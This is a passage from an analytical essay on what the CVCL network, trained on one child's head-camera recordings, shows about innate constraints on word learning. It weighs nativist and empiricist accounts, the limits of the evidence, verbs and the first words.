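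A more informative test would be to give a network scenes already divided into objects and see whether it learns better. *What can linguistics and deep learning contribute to each other?* recommends this kind of test for any proposed constraint, since a constraint that does not help learning explains little. Buckner similarly suggests building some systems on nativist principles and others on empiricist ones, then comparing them. BabyMind, the version of CVCL that receives frames divided into regions, is a small experiment of this kind. It improved on CVCL by a small and uncertain amount, which is mild evidence that dividing the scene into objects helps less than one would expect, although a test with whole frames may not show the benefit of knowing about objects.

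Fodor's account is the hardest to test. As Marcus summarizes it, people acquire new concepts by combining innate ones, so a child can connect "ball" only with a concept that she already has or can construct. A follower of Fodor could deny that CVCL's embedding for "ball" is a concept, which would make the network irrelevant to the theory. Or he could treat the network's simplest visual features as its innate concepts. The theory would then be hard to tell apart from Buckner's empiricism, which holds that the mind uses general-purpose operations to derive its simple concepts from what the senses supply.

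Markman later left open where her constraints come from and whether they are specific to language. That position accepts step 4 of the argument without step 5. It fits well with the networks trained on speech and pictures that learned to match new words with new objects, since nobody built this preference in. However, the bilingual versions of these networks suggest that the preference was not an assumption that each object has only one name.

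Smith's account fits CVCL best, but the results support only half of it. CVCL learned its words without special biases, but nobody has shown that it then developed any, because Vong and colleagues tested it only on words from its training data.

Tomasello and, in his later work, Bloom emphasize the child's understanding of what other people are attending to and trying to say. CVCL lacks this understanding, which may explain some of its errors. For example, it connected "hand" with sand, which a child who could tell what Sam's parents meant would not have done. The network still learned many other words, so this understanding does not seem necessary for every early noun. But Sam's own social abilities affected what the camera recorded, which makes the network's success harder to interpret.

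### What Vong and colleagues claim

Vong and colleagues list several things that might help a child learn words, including mutual exclusivity, the shape bias, grammar, social cues and testing hypotheses about a word. They accept that experiments support each of these, and add that building them into a network might improve its learning if they do not already emerge from training. They conclude that such aids are "not essential for making genuine progress on word learning" from one child's experience, but they explicitly do not rule them out, especially later in development.

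This claim is modest, but elsewhere in the article they write that association and learned visual features are "sufficient" to acquire the links between words and things. CVCL failed to learn some words, so this is true only of the ones it learned. Vong and Lake later concluded from the recordings of three children that many words are learnable "without the need for additional linguistic inductive biases". This conclusion covers only linguistic biases, so it is compatible with inborn knowledge of objects or of people.

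Scientific American went further, reporting that machine learning research shows preprogrammed assumptions are unnecessary for learning word meanings swiftly from minimal data. The network went through its recordings up to 400 times, so "swiftly" is wrong. Researchers have made similarly broad claims about grammar. *On the proper role of linguistically-oriented deep net analysis in linguistic theorizing* (2021) quotes several, including the claim that a network's success would be evidence "against the innatist hypothesis".

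Vong and colleagues also question how the problem is usually set up. According to step 1, the child searches a vast list of possible meanings, which makes success without constraints seem hopeless. CVCL does not search such a list. Training adjusts its embeddings a little at a time, so the number of possible meanings matters less than which ones this process reaches easily. A bias is still needed, but it lies in the architecture and the training method instead of in a list of permitted meanings.

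### When a network's success applies to children

Warstadt and Bowman explain when a network's success can tell us about people. Researchers train a network without something that supposedly helps children, such as an innate constraint. If the network still learns, and has no other advantage over a child, then a child should also be able to learn without the constraint. The network can have other biases, as any network must, but its general-purpose biases must be no stronger than a child's.

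We could be certain that CVCL's success applies to children only if the model had no advantages over Sam. It had some disadvantages, but it also had advantages, notably that its input was already separated into words and that it went through the same recordings many times.

The network's own biases may also give it an advantage over people. Warstadt and Bowman cite Baroni's objection that neural networks have biases too strong for the networks to provide much evidence about how people learn language. They reply that untrained networks have little preference for the rules of human language, since the same designs also work well on other problems. They were discussing networks that learn from text, and they accept that nobody can be certain such networks have no innate advantage over people.

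They also propose a way to measure how much a learner's starting state helps. If P(e) is the probability that a learner grows up in environment e, then:

innate advantage = Σ P(e), summed over every environment in which the learner reaches an acceptable result

Suppose a learner without constraints on words learns "ball" in 60 of 100 equally likely homes, and a learner who makes the whole-object assumption learns it in 95. Their scores are 0.60 and 0.95. One success in one home shows only that the unconstrained learner's score is above zero, which is equivalent to Sullivan's "at least one case." This refutes the claim that learning without constraints on words is impossible. But almost all children learn common nouns, so a full explanation needs a learner whose score is close to 1.

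Networks of this kind learned words from the recordings of all three SAYCam children. A learner that succeeded in only half of all homes would still have a 1 in 8 chance of succeeding in three picked at random, and these three families were not a random sample. Recordings from more children would strengthen the evidence. Warstadt and Bowman acknowledge that measuring innate advantage in people is impractical.

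A network's failure is much harder to interpret than its success. A failure would show that children need a constraint only if the network lacked that constraint but had every other advantage a child has, and no existing network comes close to that. The poor results from the BabyView recordings are therefore not evidence for innate constraints, and neither is CVCL's sharp drop in accuracy when researchers trained it on Sam's recordings only once and in order. When Cacioli's text-only models showed no mutual exclusivity, he took it as evidence about the kind of input a learner needs, and explicitly not as support for nativism.

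*Nativism and empiricism in artificial intelligence* argues that poverty-of-the-stimulus arguments about people do not show that machines need innate knowledge, because machines often have far more data. For the same reason, a network's success after training on hundreds of millions of captioned pictures is weak evidence of what a child can learn. CVCL is better evidence because its training data came from one child.

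### Whether children learn in the same way

Even a perfect demonstration that a method can work would not show that children use it. Linda Smith, whose own theory the CVCL results favour, told Scientific American that the study is "an elegant demonstration" but not sufficient evidence of what happens when a child learns language.

The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science distinguishes models that formalize the task a learner must solve from models that describe the learner's mental processes. CVCL is more convincing as a model of the task, because it shows that the recordings contain enough information for a fairly general learner to connect many words with things. Treating it as a model of Sam's mind would require evidence that the two learn in similar ways.

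Children's mistakes are a good source of such evidence. Margolis and Laurence describe a stage in which some English-speaking children repeat a question word, as in "What do you think what Cookie Monster eats?" The children do this systematically, repeating single words such as "what" and "who" but not phrases such as "which Smurf". Adults do not speak English this way, but German follows the same pattern, which suggests that the children are not simply copying what they hear. Showing that a network can learn to form correct questions would not explain these mistakes.

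Brenden Lake, who led the work on CVCL, told Scientific American that the words that were easy or hard for the model do not match the ones children learn fastest. The simpler networks that he and Vong tested also failed to match people on mutual exclusivity. These differences suggest that children have something the networks lack, but they do not show whether it is innate, learned from other experience, or better input.

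Marcus also argues for innateness by comparing species. Chimpanzees raised among people did not acquire human language, so he concludes that people must be born with learning mechanisms that chimpanzees lack. CVCL does not explain this difference. But what chimpanzees lack could be a general learning mechanism or an ability to understand other people, so the comparison does not specifically favour innate constraints on word learning.

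*How Linguistics Learned to Stop Worrying and Love the Language Models* (2025) argues that language models are not a complete theory of language but are highly informative about how people learn it, a middle position it also attributes to Portelance and Jasbi, among others. Vong and Lake cite Portelance and Jasbi in calling for more realistic models that can also learn from actions and social interaction.

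### Sam's part in the recordings

Sam may have done some of the work of learning words before CVCL received any data, because his actions and attention affected what the camera recorded and what his parents talked about.

This is not an unfair advantage if the question is whether a child needs constraints on what words mean, because every child who can see and move gets the same help. A child who already looks at interesting objects, and whose parents name them, may not need such constraints.

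Sam's choice of what to look at matters if the question is what a child needs in total. If he looked at whole objects because he was born expecting the world to contain them, then CVCL benefited from that inborn knowledge without having it. The same is true if he could follow his parents' gaze because he understood something about their minds. CVCL's results therefore cannot show that a learner could do without innate knowledge of objects or people. To test whether the child's choice of view helps, researchers could record the same rooms and conversations with a head camera and a fixed wall camera, then train one network on each. If the network trained on the fixed camera's video did much worse, that would suggest that the child's choice of view had helped the other network learn. The comparison would not remove the child's influence completely, because the child's behaviour would still affect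 what the parents said.

Vong and Lake cite experiments in which children learned new words by overhearing them, but often only if the words were relevant to what the children could see. This suggests that children, like CVCL, benefit when speech matches what they see, even if it isn't addressed to them.

### Verbs, abstract words and the first words

Learning a few dozen names for visible things is only a small part of learning a vocabulary. Eva Portelance made this point to Scientific American, noting that children also begin to grasp verbs, sentence structure and abstract concepts early on.

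Verbs are difficult because one scene often fits several of them. Whenever a dog chases a cat, the cat is also fleeing from the dog, so a child cannot separate "chase" from "flee" just by watching many chases. The psychologist Lila Gleitman argued in 1990 that children use sentence structure to tell such verbs apart. If a child hears "the dog is blicking the cat" during a chase, she can infer from the subject of the sentence that "blick" probably means "chase". CVCL cannot use this clue because it ignores word order. Vong and colleagues tested a version that uses word order, but only on nouns. For abstract words such as "think", even the right video frame may show nothing relevant.

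This is a serious limit on what CVCL shows, but it supports nativism only if children could not learn the necessary grammar. Vong and Lake cite studies in which networks learned some aspects of grammar from a single child's data. A child might therefore learn some nouns by association, use them to work out basic sentence structure, and then use that structure to learn verbs. Nobody has yet shown a network doing all of this from one child's recordings.

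CVCL's results also leave open whether any words can be learned by nine months. Infants begin to connect words with things at 6 to 9 months, but CVCL was trained on recordings that ran until Sam was 25 months old. Its results show only that many words can be learned from a sample of a child's first two years.

An infant of six months has already had half a year of looking and listening, which weakens any nativist argument that such early learning must depend on inborn constraints. Even the signs of mutual exclusivity that Pomiechowska found at 12 months come several months after the first words. The earliest words therefore give little support to a constraint that depends on already knowing some names, and more to inborn knowledge of objects, which infants could use from the start. SAYCam cannot settle whether early learning needs inborn constraints, because its recordings begin at 6 to 8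 months and leave out most of what an infant saw and heard before learning her first words.
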